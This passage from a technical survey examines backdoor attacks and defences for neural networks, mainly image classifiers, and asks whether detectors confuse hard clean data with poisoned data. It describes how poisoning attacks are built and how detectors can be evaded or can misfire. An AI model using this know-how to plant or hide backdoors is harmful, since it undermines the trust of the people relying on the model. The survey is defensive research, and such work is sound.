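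How well this works depends on how learnable the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With samples of about $m$ inputs, a suitable learner mispredicts a random clean input with probability at most $v/m$, and the majority vote raises a false alarm with probability at most $2v/m$. The defender can't make $m$ much larger than $1/(5\varepsilon)$, because larger samples would too often include inputs that the backdoor affects. At that sample size, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $10v\varepsilon$. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this limit is 0.1% if the VC dimension is 100 and 10% if it is 10,000. With richer classes of functions, the defence is reliable only against backdoors that affect fewer inputs.

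This false positive rate is an average over ordinary inputs, so it can be low even when the rate on hard ones is high. Suppose 1% of clean inputs are exceptions that the original model memorised and the re-learned functions always get wrong. The defence would flag all of them, and its overall false positive rate could still be only 1%. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives no separate guarantee for hard inputs.

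Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence for decision trees that involves no re-learning. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. The defender flags any input that takes unusually many questions to reach its leaf. If inputs are uniformly random and no path repeats a question, a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves at most about one input in a million gets that far. A backdoor that affects few inputs tends to involve a deep leaf. A legitimate rule for a rare case would too, but such cases almost never come up when inputs are uniformly random. They might come up much more often in real data.

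If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class in this game. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes are rich enough for an attacker to hide backdoors from every efficient detector.

### The local learning coefficient

In another version of their defence, Christiano and colleagues replace re-learning with sampling. The defender draws random functions close to the received one and checks whether they agree with it on the suspect input. Researchers use similar sampling in the space of a network's weights to estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of a trained network's solution.

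Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much the weights can vary without doing much harm. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the loss at the trained weights, which are assumed to sit at a local minimum. As $t$ approaches zero,

$$V(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}(-\log t)^{q-1}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, $q$ is a positive whole number and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. When $q$ is 1, the volume is simply proportional to $t^{\lambda}$.

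For a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the coefficient is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the coefficient is 1/4, and halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by only 16%. More of the nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution counts as simpler. In classical statistical models the coefficient is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to the coefficient.

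To estimate the coefficient, Lau and colleagues take small, noisy training steps from the trained weights, with a pull that keeps the network close to where it started. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left[\,\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $w^*$ is the trained weights and the bar marks an average over the sampled weights.

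No published study appears to use the local learning coefficient itself to detect backdoors. Because it measures complexity, it should also respond to hard clean tasks, but this is an inference rather than an experimental result. The coefficient also depends on how the model is trained. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (how much each update continues in the direction of earlier ones) all lowered the estimate.

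The closest study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), uses the same kind of sampling to judge inputs. The method records the model's loss on a suspect input and on a small set of trusted examples as the weights vary. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably handles the input the same way as the trusted examples. A weak correlation counts as a sign of a backdoor. On language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across the types of backdoor tested.

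Keenan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a backdoor which leaves clean accuracy intact must mostly depend on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on trusted data. The same could be true of a rare clean category with no examples in the trusted set. They define an anomaly relative to that set, and they report preliminary evidence that their method also picks out adversarial images and images from outside the training distribution. It may therefore flag hard clean inputs when the trusted set contains nothing like them. The method uses correlation instead of covariance because the loss on anomalous inputs varies more as the weights change, and correlation ignores the size of that variation. If hard clean inputs also have more variable losses, this choice removes one way for difficulty to affect the score.

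### Trigger strength and ease of learning

In the theories above, the trigger matters mainly through which inputs it affects. Two papers from 2026 analyse trigger strength, and their results bear on whether poisoned examples are hard or easy.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study simple classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of data, in the case where the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction and gives them the other class's label. At test time, the strength of the trigger is fixed. For a squared loss and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the degree to which the classifier relies on the trigger is approximately

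$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training penalty on large weights. It peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then declines. If $B$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.25, for instance, the peak is at a strength of 2, and tripling the strength to 6 reduces the classifier's reliance on the trigger by 40%.

Strongly triggered examples are easy to classify, so they have less influence on the classifier. Clean accuracy therefore rises with trigger strength. Flynn and colleagues saw both patterns in a deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training data poisoned.

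In their set-up, one attack can range from hard to easy depending on the strength of the trigger. At zero strength, the poisoned examples are mislabelled clean examples, and a classifier can fit them only by memorising them or by getting clean examples wrong. As the trigger gets stronger, they become easy to separate. An experimenter matching clean and backdoored models on difficulty should therefore expect the right control to change with trigger strength. A control made for a faint trigger may be too hard for an obvious one.

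Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. The required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a linear model and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ in a model with a single adjustable nonlinear feature, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of one class. If the attacker cuts that share by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model but only about three times as strong in the nonlinear one. In both models, a small poisoned share has almost no effect on clean accuracy.

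"Easy" in their title refers to the attacker's effort, not the amount of training. Their main calculation assumes that the nonlinear feature already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger, and describes the model at the end of training. Flynn and colleagues' results also describe a fully trained classifier. Neither analysis predicts whether a network will fit poisoned examples in fewer steps than clean ones, so the evidence that it often does comes from experiments such as those in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.

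## Training examples: poisoned data compared with hard clean data

The confound between difficulty and poisoning is easiest to see in individual training examples, because a researcher who plants a backdoor knows which examples are poisoned and can track the network's loss on each one. Poisoned examples mostly look like very easy clean ones in ordinary training, but they look like very hard clean ones under some defences.

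### Poisoned examples that the network learns first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports experiments on nine attacks, each of which altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The researchers trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, normally on each poisoned dataset and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data, and for six of them the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and, in a test with BadNets, at higher poisoning rates.

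The paper's explanation is that a clean dataset always contains some hard examples, which take many passes to fit, while the trigger gives the network a shortcut for the poisoned ones. If so, the hard examples slow the clean average, and comparing averages doesn't show whether the network learns poisoned examples faster than *easy* clean ones.

Another measurement in the paper suggests that the losses of poisoned and clean images overlap a great deal. After 20 passes of ordinary training on data poisoned with BadNets, the researchers selected the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. In CIFAR-10, only 130 of these 500 images (26%) were poisoned, compared with about 50 expected in a random selection. The share was 21% in a 12-class subset of ImageNet and 89% in GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. By the twentieth pass, the network had also fitted many clean images, and their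 losses were just as low.

A detector that flags low loss produces false positives on easy clean images. It would almost never flag hard clean images, so they would be a poor control. The control has to match the poisoned examples in difficulty, so it should consist of clean examples that the network learns very quickly.

The defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* deals with the overlap by changing how the network trains. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ on each example with

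$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images tend to hover around the threshold, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that they escape below it. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. With this change, every isolated image was poisoned in the BadNets tests on all three datasets.

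By this point the network has learned the backdoor, so the defender has to remove it. The network trains for another 60 passes on all the data to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 passes, training lowers the loss on the rest of the data but raises it on the isolated images, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%.

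It worked less well against Blend, which still succeeded 16 to 25% of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers suspect that Blend's faint pattern, which covers the whole image, resembles natural artefacts that clean images can also have.

The defence isolates 1% of the images whether or not any are poisoned, so on clean data every image it isolates is a false positive. When the researchers ran it on clean data, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1.5 on the other two datasets. They did not break the false positives down by difficulty.

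### Poisoned examples that are slow to learn

Wu and colleagues tested for the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, PreAct-ResNet18, and varied the poisoning rate and trigger strength. In most cases the loss again fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates made the loss on poisoned images fall even faster.

Some of the BadNets runs were exceptions. In these runs, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, but the attack success rate on test images was well above the clean accuracy. The network had learned the backdoor without ever fitting the poisoned training images particularly well.

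Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation explains this exception. Training programs often crop or shift each image at random, which can cut off a small trigger patch. An image that has lost its patch but kept the attacker's label is in effect a mislabelled clean image, which is hard to fit. The attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* ran without augmentation, which may be why no such exception appeared there. If this is right, the same poisoned images can be easy to fit without augmentation and hard to fit with it.

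Wu and colleagues also found a case where the isolation step failed completely. The label-consistent attack adds a trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. On CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but all 500 were clean when it was 5%. At the lower rate, a defender would have made the network unlearn 500 clean images and left the backdoor intact.

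They attribute this to a smaller gap in loss at the lower rate. Class size may also be a reason. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the rate is a share of the whole training set, at 10% every image in the target class has the trigger, and the network can recognise the class by the trigger alone. At 5%, half the class has no trigger, so the network must also learn what the class looks like.

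Forgetting events, the measure from Toneva and colleagues, gave more consistent results. The network rarely forgot a poisoned image once it had learned it. Randomly relabelled images are among the most forgotten, so a forgetting count might help distinguish poisoned images from ordinary labelling mistakes. It would be less useful for distinguishing them from easy clean images, which networks also rarely forget.

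An attacker can also choose hard images to poison, so an image's natural difficulty is weak evidence about whether it is clean.

### Splitting the data by change in loss

Some defences look for high loss instead of low loss. They train a network in a way that gives it little chance to learn the trigger. If a training image shows a stop sign with a red polygon and is labelled "speed limit", the network predicts "stop", so its loss on the attacker's label is high. But its loss is also high on clean images that it can't yet classify, so the false positives are now hard clean images.

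Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, ran into this problem and built a defence, ASD, around it. ASD sorts the training images into a clean pool and a polluted pool. The network trains on the clean pool with its labels and on the polluted pool without them, so it can learn from the polluted images what such pictures look like but not what the attacker wants it to call them. The pools change as training goes on:

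1. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class. Every five passes it grows by ten images per class, always those with the lowest loss in their class. Everything else is in the polluted pool.
2. After pass 60, the clean pool becomes the half of the whole training set with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Without a quota for each class, fewer poisoned images from the target class get in.
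3. After pass 90, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network and trains the copy for one pass on all the data with all the labels, including the attacker's. It then compares each image's loss before and after that pass. The images whose loss fell least join the clean pool, and ASD discards the copy. Training of the original network ends at pass 120, or pass 100 on GTSRB.

Gao and colleagues added the last stage because the network's clean accuracy after the first two was still slightly below normal. In a run with BadNets, most clean images had losses near zero, but some had losses as high as those of the poisoned images. After one pass of ordinary training, the copy's losses had dropped to about zero on the poisoned images but had fallen much less on the hard clean ones.

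Their main tests used six attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 5%, except for a clean-label attack that altered a quarter of the target class. On CIFAR-10, ASD cut the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.3%. The method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cut the attack success rate to 2.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 88.7%. It did worst against Refool, which adds a fake reflection, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Gao and colleagues attribute these losses to clean images among those it isolated and unlearned.

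Hard clean images matter a lot for accuracy. When Gao and colleagues left out the last stage in a separate test, with 20% poisoning for most of the attacks, clean accuracy reached only about 80%. A defence that can't separate hard clean images from poisoned ones can still block the backdoor, but it also discards labels that the network needs to classify clean images accurately.

Gao and colleagues also ran the closest thing in this literature to a control with hard clean examples. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, they defined the 5,000 clean images with the highest loss as hard and counted how many reached the clean pool in the last 30 passes. ASD admitted far more of them than DBD, a 2022 defence that also treats low-loss images as clean, and both admitted similarly few poisoned images.

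This check covers only one attack. It also uses the network being defended to identify hard images, so the list of hard images changes from pass to pass. Difficulty scores from separate clean networks, such as EL2N scores averaged over several runs, would make the test more independent.

ASD also depends on its 100 trusted starting images. It still worked when up to three of them were poisoned, but with four poisoned images, two of the four attacks tested succeeded about 99% of the time.

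### Why the change works when the level doesn't

A training example can have a high loss because the network has not yet learned its label, although it easily could, or because the label is hard to fit. A short burst of training distinguishes these cases, since the loss falls much faster in the first. For example, suppose a poisoned image and a hard clean image both start with a loss of 6. After one more pass, the poisoned image's loss is 0.1 and the hard clean image's is 4.5.

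A standard approximation helps to explain why poisoned images fall so fast. If the network takes one small training step on $n$ examples, the loss on example $i$ falls by about

$$\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta') \approx \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell_j(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, $\beta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla \ell_j$ is the gradient for example $j$, the direction in which changing the weights raises its loss fastest. Each term in the sum is large and positive when fitting example $j$ also helps the network fit example $i$.

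Poisoned images have the same trigger and the same label, so fitting one helps the model fit all the others. In an idealised case where 2,500 poisoned images have identical gradients, all 2,500 contribute equally to reducing the loss on each one, while a hard clean image that resembles nothing else in the dataset gets a contribution only from itself. Real gradients overlap less neatly, but Wu and colleagues report that a measure of gradient agreement stayed high for longer on poisoned images than on clean ones, which is consistent with this account.

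The change in loss is only useful if the network hasn't learned the trigger yet. In ordinary training, the loss on poisoned images is often near zero after two passes, so it can't fall much further. ASD can use the change at pass 90 because it has withheld the labels of most poisoned images until then.

This also means that the change in loss detects structure shared between images rather than poison itself. As with Khaddaj and colleagues' strongest-feature assumption, similar clean images, such as photographs of a rare dog breed, could therefore be wrongly flagged as poisoned. The hard images in CIFAR-10 are probably more varied, and so easier for ASD to classify as clean.

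Gao and colleagues tried to defeat ASD with a trigger designed to make the loss on poisoned images fall as slowly as on clean ones. ASD still held the attack success rate to 1.4%. They think the trigger, which they had optimised on a different network, didn't transfer well. If so, this test is weak evidence of how ASD would handle a trigger that really was slow to learn.

Two defences from 2025, BaDLoss and Telltale, use loss trajectories, which record an example's loss throughout training rather than at one or two points. A trajectory shows whether an image's loss dropped at once or slowly, even if it reaches zero either way. These defences still need a control, because some clean images also have unusual trajectories. A fair test would report the false positive rate separately for clean images that the network learned early, late or never.

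### Making clean data hard on purpose

ASD has to find the hard clean images among the poisoned ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoid this search in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* by using confusion training, which makes nearly all clean images hard. The method requires a small set of images known to contain no trigger, and they suggest 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

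The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns both the normal task and any backdoor. Training then continues on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data. The other consists of trusted images with random wrong labels, which the program redraws at every step so that the network can't memorise them. The combined loss is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

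where $\lambda$ is larger than 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the suspect data. They destroy the link between what an image shows and its label. They don't affect the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, because no trusted image has the trigger. The network ends up failing on most clean images but still giving the attacker's label to poisoned ones, and the defender flags every image whose label it still predicts.

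Qi and colleagues repeat this several times. After each round they drop the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so the share of poisoned images in the remaining data rises. They also search for the likely target class and flag only images in that class.

Confusion training was tested against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, with poisoning rates kept as low as possible. Averaged over three runs, it found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every case, with false positive rates of at most 3.5%.

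They also ran the method on unpoisoned data, where it flagged 2.2% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 3.3% in GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the false positive rate under nine of the eleven attacks on that dataset, and the GTSRB figure is higher than the rate under all nine attacks there. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that each round keeps the images the network still fits best, so it keeps clean images when none are poisoned.

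The published rates cover all clean images and aren't broken down by difficulty. Clean images that are hard because they're ambiguous should mostly avoid being flagged, because the confused network can't fit them either. Clean images whose features are missing from the trusted set seem more likely to be flagged, as with Keenan and colleagues' method, because the wrong labels may barely change what the network has learned about them.

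Clean datasets differ in ways other than difficulty that can set off a detector, and a control matched only on difficulty would miss them. In the same tests, one of the older detectors that Qi and colleagues included for comparison looks for artefacts in an image's frequency spectrum. With no poison in either dataset, it flagged 0.8% of CIFAR-10 and 34.4% of GTSRB. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because GTSRB is the easier dataset. Undefended networks in Gao and colleagues' tests averaged 97% accuracy on it and 94% on CIFAR-10.

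### Training a network to specialise in the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, start from the observation that the backdoor is usually easier to learn than the normal task. Their defence, HARVEY, therefore trains a reference network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. It scores each image by

$$C\,(1 - p(y \mid x))$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's label and $C$ is a constant. The score is low when the network agrees with the label.

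HARVEY first trains an ordinary network for 20 passes and takes the lowest-scoring half of the images as suspects. It trains a new reference network on the suspects, then trains it for one pass to misclassify the other images. The reference network scores the whole dataset again, and every image with a score below $C/2$, meaning that the network gives its label a probability above one half, becomes a suspect. The next round trains mainly on the lowest-scoring half of these suspects. In Zhao and Wressnegger's example, the split stabilizes after about ten rounds.

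Before HARVEY's last split, its reference network is so biased towards the attacker's label that most clean images of the target class are still among the suspects. To recover them, HARVEY splits the suspects once more with the reference network from the first round, which can still do the normal task to some extent. A control for HARVEY should therefore include both easy and hard clean images from the target class, because its errors are concentrated there before the last split.

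Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with DBD and with D-ST, which screens images by how sensitive the network's response is to transformations such as rotation. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for a clean-label attack. These are the average shares of poisoned images that each method found across six attacks:

| Dataset and network | DBD | D-ST | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 (small) | 66% | 39% | 99.7% |
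| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 60% | 85% | 99.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1% | 67% | 99.7% |

The first two rows use the same dataset and attacks but different networks. Against BadNets, D-ST found 7% of the poisoned images with the small network and nearly all of them with the larger one. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this difference to the small network's inability to fully learn the normal task. Against WaNet, however, D-ST found more of the poisoned images with the small network (42%) than with the larger one (24%).

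DBD did far worse than chance on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It treats the half of the images with the lowest loss as clean, so choosing at random would put 50% of the poisoned images in the other half, but DBD put only 1% there. For the BadNets attack, more than 99% of the poisoned images ended up in the supposedly clean half, where they made up about 20% of the data, twice their original share.

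DBD assumes that poisoned images have a higher loss than clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute DBD's failure to the difficulty of learning the normal task, which makes the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap. In this case the order was almost completely reversed, with clean images having the higher loss. The comparison changes both the dataset and the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Still, it suggests that a signature of poisoning can pick out clean images instead when the clean data are hard enough.

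HARVEY avoids this problem because its reference network doesn't need to learn the normal task well, but it flags many clean images. With BadNets on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, 56% of the flagged images were poisoned. That implies HARVEY flagged about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 9%. The final network's accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 93.8% without a defence.

The published precision and recall figures are for whole datasets, so they don't show whether HARVEY flags hard images more often than easy ones. But the small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the clean images HARVEY flagged were easy, or at least similar to others it kept. ASD lost a lot of accuracy without the hard clean images, whereas networks can often be trained without many of the easy ones and lose little accuracy.

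### From examples to whole models

These studies compare examples within a single network. The poisoned and clean images share the same training run, learning rate and stopping rule, which removes many confounds. But comparisons within one network can't show how a harder task changes a network as a whole, and the overall task can be harder even when the poisoned images are easy to learn.

Most of the methods here also need the training data. An auditor who has only the trained network would have to look for traces in its weights or outputs, and a trigger that was easy to learn doesn't necessarily leave a small trace.

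A defender also cannot detect backdoored models by counting how many training examples a good detector of poisoned examples flags. Confusion training flagged 2.2% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, or about 1,100 images. When the dataset was poisoned with the BadNets attack, it flagged all the poisoned images and 1.0% of the clean ones, or about 500. If the attacker had poisoned 0.3% of the dataset, or 150 images, it would have flagged about 650 images in total, fewer than in the unpoisoned dataset.

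The number of examples can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A training run on CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 losses to compare, but only one network. Qi and colleagues repeated their main experiments three times, which is enough to show that the detection rates for examples are fairly stable. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often a detector would wrongly flag a clean network. To estimate that, a researcher has to train many clean networks, some on hard tasks, and score each one.

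## Image and text classifiers: clean models that detectors flag

TrojAI trained about 9,600 clean models, so its testers saw many false alarms. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme, and they call error rate and overall accuracy significant confounders in backdoor detection. If a classifier keeps mistaking one kind of traffic sign for another, it is hard to tell whether the cause is an attacker or poor training. The competing teams had to write filters to remove alarms caused by ordinary misclassification.

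Trigger inversion is probably prone to flagging clean models. If a clean model barely distinguishes two signs, a small change to a picture of one is enough to make the model classify it as the other. Trigger inversion searches for small patterns that change the classification, so it will find that change and may report it as a trigger.

### What TrojAI's accuracy screen controls for

The testers released only models that met an accuracy requirement. They put at most four triggers in a model, partly because more triggers risked more misclassification. The official datasets contained 19,264 models, and the testers had another 28,235 that had failed the accuracy requirement or were surplus.

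A minimum accuracy makes the clean and backdoored groups more alike, but it doesn't match them on task, architecture or amount of training. A clean model that learns 100 similar signs may reach that accuracy after a long training run, and its weights may still have moved unusually far.

The screen also removes clean models that did badly on hard tasks, and these are probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms. People who download models from strangers have no such screen, so false positive rates measured on TrojAI's models may be too low for the models they download.

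TrojAI's experience is good evidence that inaccurate clean models set off detectors. It is weaker evidence that task difficulty sets them off, because a model can be inaccurate for other reasons, such as a poorly chosen learning rate or too little data. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of inaccuracy, a researcher would need equally accurate clean models trained on tasks of different difficulty.

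### Natural trojans

TrojAI calls a backdoor a "trojan". A natural trojan is a weakness that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. It might label a horse in a field as a cow, so an attacker could use grass as a trigger even though nobody put a backdoor in the model.

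An alarm on this model would be a false positive for an auditor looking for tampering, but it could still be useful, since Reese and colleagues report that some of the programme's detection methods can help find and fix such flaws. As with the cats in hats that Khaddaj and colleagues created, an auditor may not be able to tell from the model alone whether the association was deliberate.

A shortcut can make training faster. For example, a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them has less to learn than one that learns their shape. Clean models with natural trojans may therefore be common among those that were easy to train, and a control group of hard-clean models could miss them.

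Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained network fail, cause a similar problem. Some alterations work on many images, and a detector that finds one in a clean network may mistake it for a trigger. TrojAI's testers tried to make their models reasonably resistant to such alterations, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples and misclassification still affected the results.

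### A test on 48 clean models

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tested their detector on clean image classifiers and reported the false alarms by number of classes. For each class, the detector trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, to push the network towards that class while the original weights stay fixed. It then measures the size of the adapter's update relative to the original weights, which Arazzi and Nocera call its energy, and how closely the update aligns with those weights.

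Their hypothesis is that a backdoor gives the attacker's chosen class a shortcut, so a small, well-aligned update is enough. The score for class $c$ is

$$P_c = z_C(c) - z_E(c)$$

where $z_C$ is the alignment and $z_E$ is the energy, each standardised across the classes of the same network. The program calculates the scores twice, once with real clean images and once with synthetic images generated from the network. Each calculation produces a shortlist of suspect classes, and an alarm depends on the shortlists overlapping.

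Arazzi and Nocera trained three clean models for each combination of four architectures and four datasets, 48 in total. The detector wrongly flagged 12 of them:

| Datasets | Classes | Clean models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 10 each | 24 | 10 (41.7%) |
| GTSRB and CIFAR-100 | 43 and 100 | 24 | 2 (8.3%) |

They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since two shortlists are less likely to overlap by accident when there are more classes to choose from. A rough calculation supports this. If each shortlist contained two classes picked at random from $K$, the probability that they share at least one would be

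$$1 - \binom{K-2}{2}\Big/\binom{K}{2}$$

This probability is 38% for ten classes, 9% for 43 and 4% for 100. That would give about nine expected false alarms in the first row and between one and two in the second, close to the actual ten and two. Real shortlists vary in length and aren't random, but the number of classes could explain the pattern without any effect of difficulty.

The results don't rule out an effect of difficulty, because each row combines an easier dataset with a harder one. After Arazzi and Nocera repaired the backdoored models in the same study, average accuracy was about 97% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% on GTSRB and 54% on CIFAR-100. The row with the lower average accuracy had fewer false alarms, the opposite of what one would expect if difficulty were the main cause. But accuracy is only a rough measure of learning difficulty, and the number of classes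 also differs between the rows.

Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 would be more informative, because both have ten classes. But Arazzi and Nocera report only the combined total of ten alarms, which could be five on each dataset or nearly all on CIFAR-10.

The program standardises energy and alignment within each network, so a task that raised the energy of every class by the same amount would not change the scores. A clean class would stand out if it were much easier to adapt to than the others. This suggests that a demanding control for this detector would have classes of uneven difficulty. A uniformly hard task could make the detector look more robust than it is.

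### Other explanations for the adapter's score

Arazzi and Nocera tested whether difficulty explains their score, but only the difficulty of fitting the adapter. They varied the adapter's rank, which limits the complexity of its update, using 27 backdoored CIFAR-10 models at each rank. The detector identified the target class in 48% of models at rank 1, 96% at rank 8 and 100% from rank 64 upwards. Higher-rank adapters are easier to fit, so difficulty in fitting the adapter doesn't explain the signal.

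They also compared trained networks with untrained ones that had random weights. In trained networks, adapting to familiar images took less energy than adapting to unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 for one architecture and 0.99 for another. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, with AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.25. The researchers call these values chance, but chance is 0.5, and values this low mean the order was mostly reversed.

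This shows that the energy measurement depends on something the network has learned. But an untrained network hasn't learned any task, so the result doesn't show how the score responds to a hard clean task. The relevant comparison would be a clean network trained on a harder task.

The size of the target class is another possible explanation. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the data and gave all of it the same label. With ten classes, the target class holds about 28% of the training data instead of 10%. Arazzi and Nocera note that anyone with the training set could find the target by counting labels, and their comparison excludes detectors that need it. But a network's weights may also reflect the sizes of its classes, so an adapter could respond to an oversized class as well as to a trigger.

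Two of their other results make this more plausible. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, adapting to the target class took unusually high energy, the reverse of the pattern on smaller datasets. They attribute this to the target class having about 21 times its normal share of the data.

They also tried adding measurements from the network's final layer, which raised the rate at which the detector correctly named a backdoored model's target from 86.7% to 90.9%. However, the share of held-out clean models on which the two calculations wrongly agreed rose from zero to about two-thirds, because the final layer tends to favour a dominant class. Testing only on backdoored models would have made this change look like an improvement.

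A clean model trained with one greatly oversized class would help separate the effect of class size from that of the backdoor. Matching clean and backdoored models on difficulty alone would not do this, because a hard-clean task can have classes of equal size.

### Backdoor distance

Difficulty is one way in which a backdoored model's task differs from the ordinary one. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, measured the difference directly. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The backdoor distance is the distance between the ordinary task's distribution $P$ and the backdoored task's distribution $Q$:

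$$d(P,Q) = \sup_{h}\left[\mathbb{E}_{P}\,h(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,h(x,y)\right]$$

where $h$ can be any function that gives each pair a value between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Suppose an attacker adds 500 triggered images based on one class and gives them another label. About 1% of the new dataset then consists of image-label pairs that never occur in the ordinary task, so the distance is about 0.01. To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide this distance by the share of ordinary inputs that the attack targets (0.1 here) and by the ratio of triggered to ordinary images in the targeted class (also 0.1). The result is close to 1 for an attack that isn't designed to resemble the ordinary task.

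They compared this adjusted distance with detectability, which they define as $2\,|a-0.5|$, where $a$ is the highest accuracy that any tested detector achieves in telling backdoored models from clean ones. Detectability is 0 when the best detector does no better than chance and 1 when it is always right.

Tang and colleagues tested six detectors against six attacks on four datasets, with 800 clean models and 4,800 backdoored ones. Across the 24 combinations of attack and dataset, distance and detectability had a correlation of 0.98. On CIFAR-10, BadNets had a distance of 0.98 and a detectability of 1.00, while TSA, which the researchers designed to have a small distance, had a distance of 0.37 and a detectability of 0.27.

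The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the 24 points form only three clusters. Four attacks have distances close to 1, one is near 0.65 and TSA is near 0.38. In a second experiment that partly addresses this, Tang and colleagues varied the strength of TSA in nine steps on CIFAR-10 and again found a correlation of 0.98, though with one attack, one dataset and two detectors. All the detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones might find the backdoors with small distances more easily.

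The researchers trained the clean and backdoored models on the same datasets, with the same optimiser and learning rate, and chose each model's architecture at random from the same four. The choice of base task therefore can't explain the results. But every clean model learned the ordinary task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detectors would flag a clean model that had learned a harder one.

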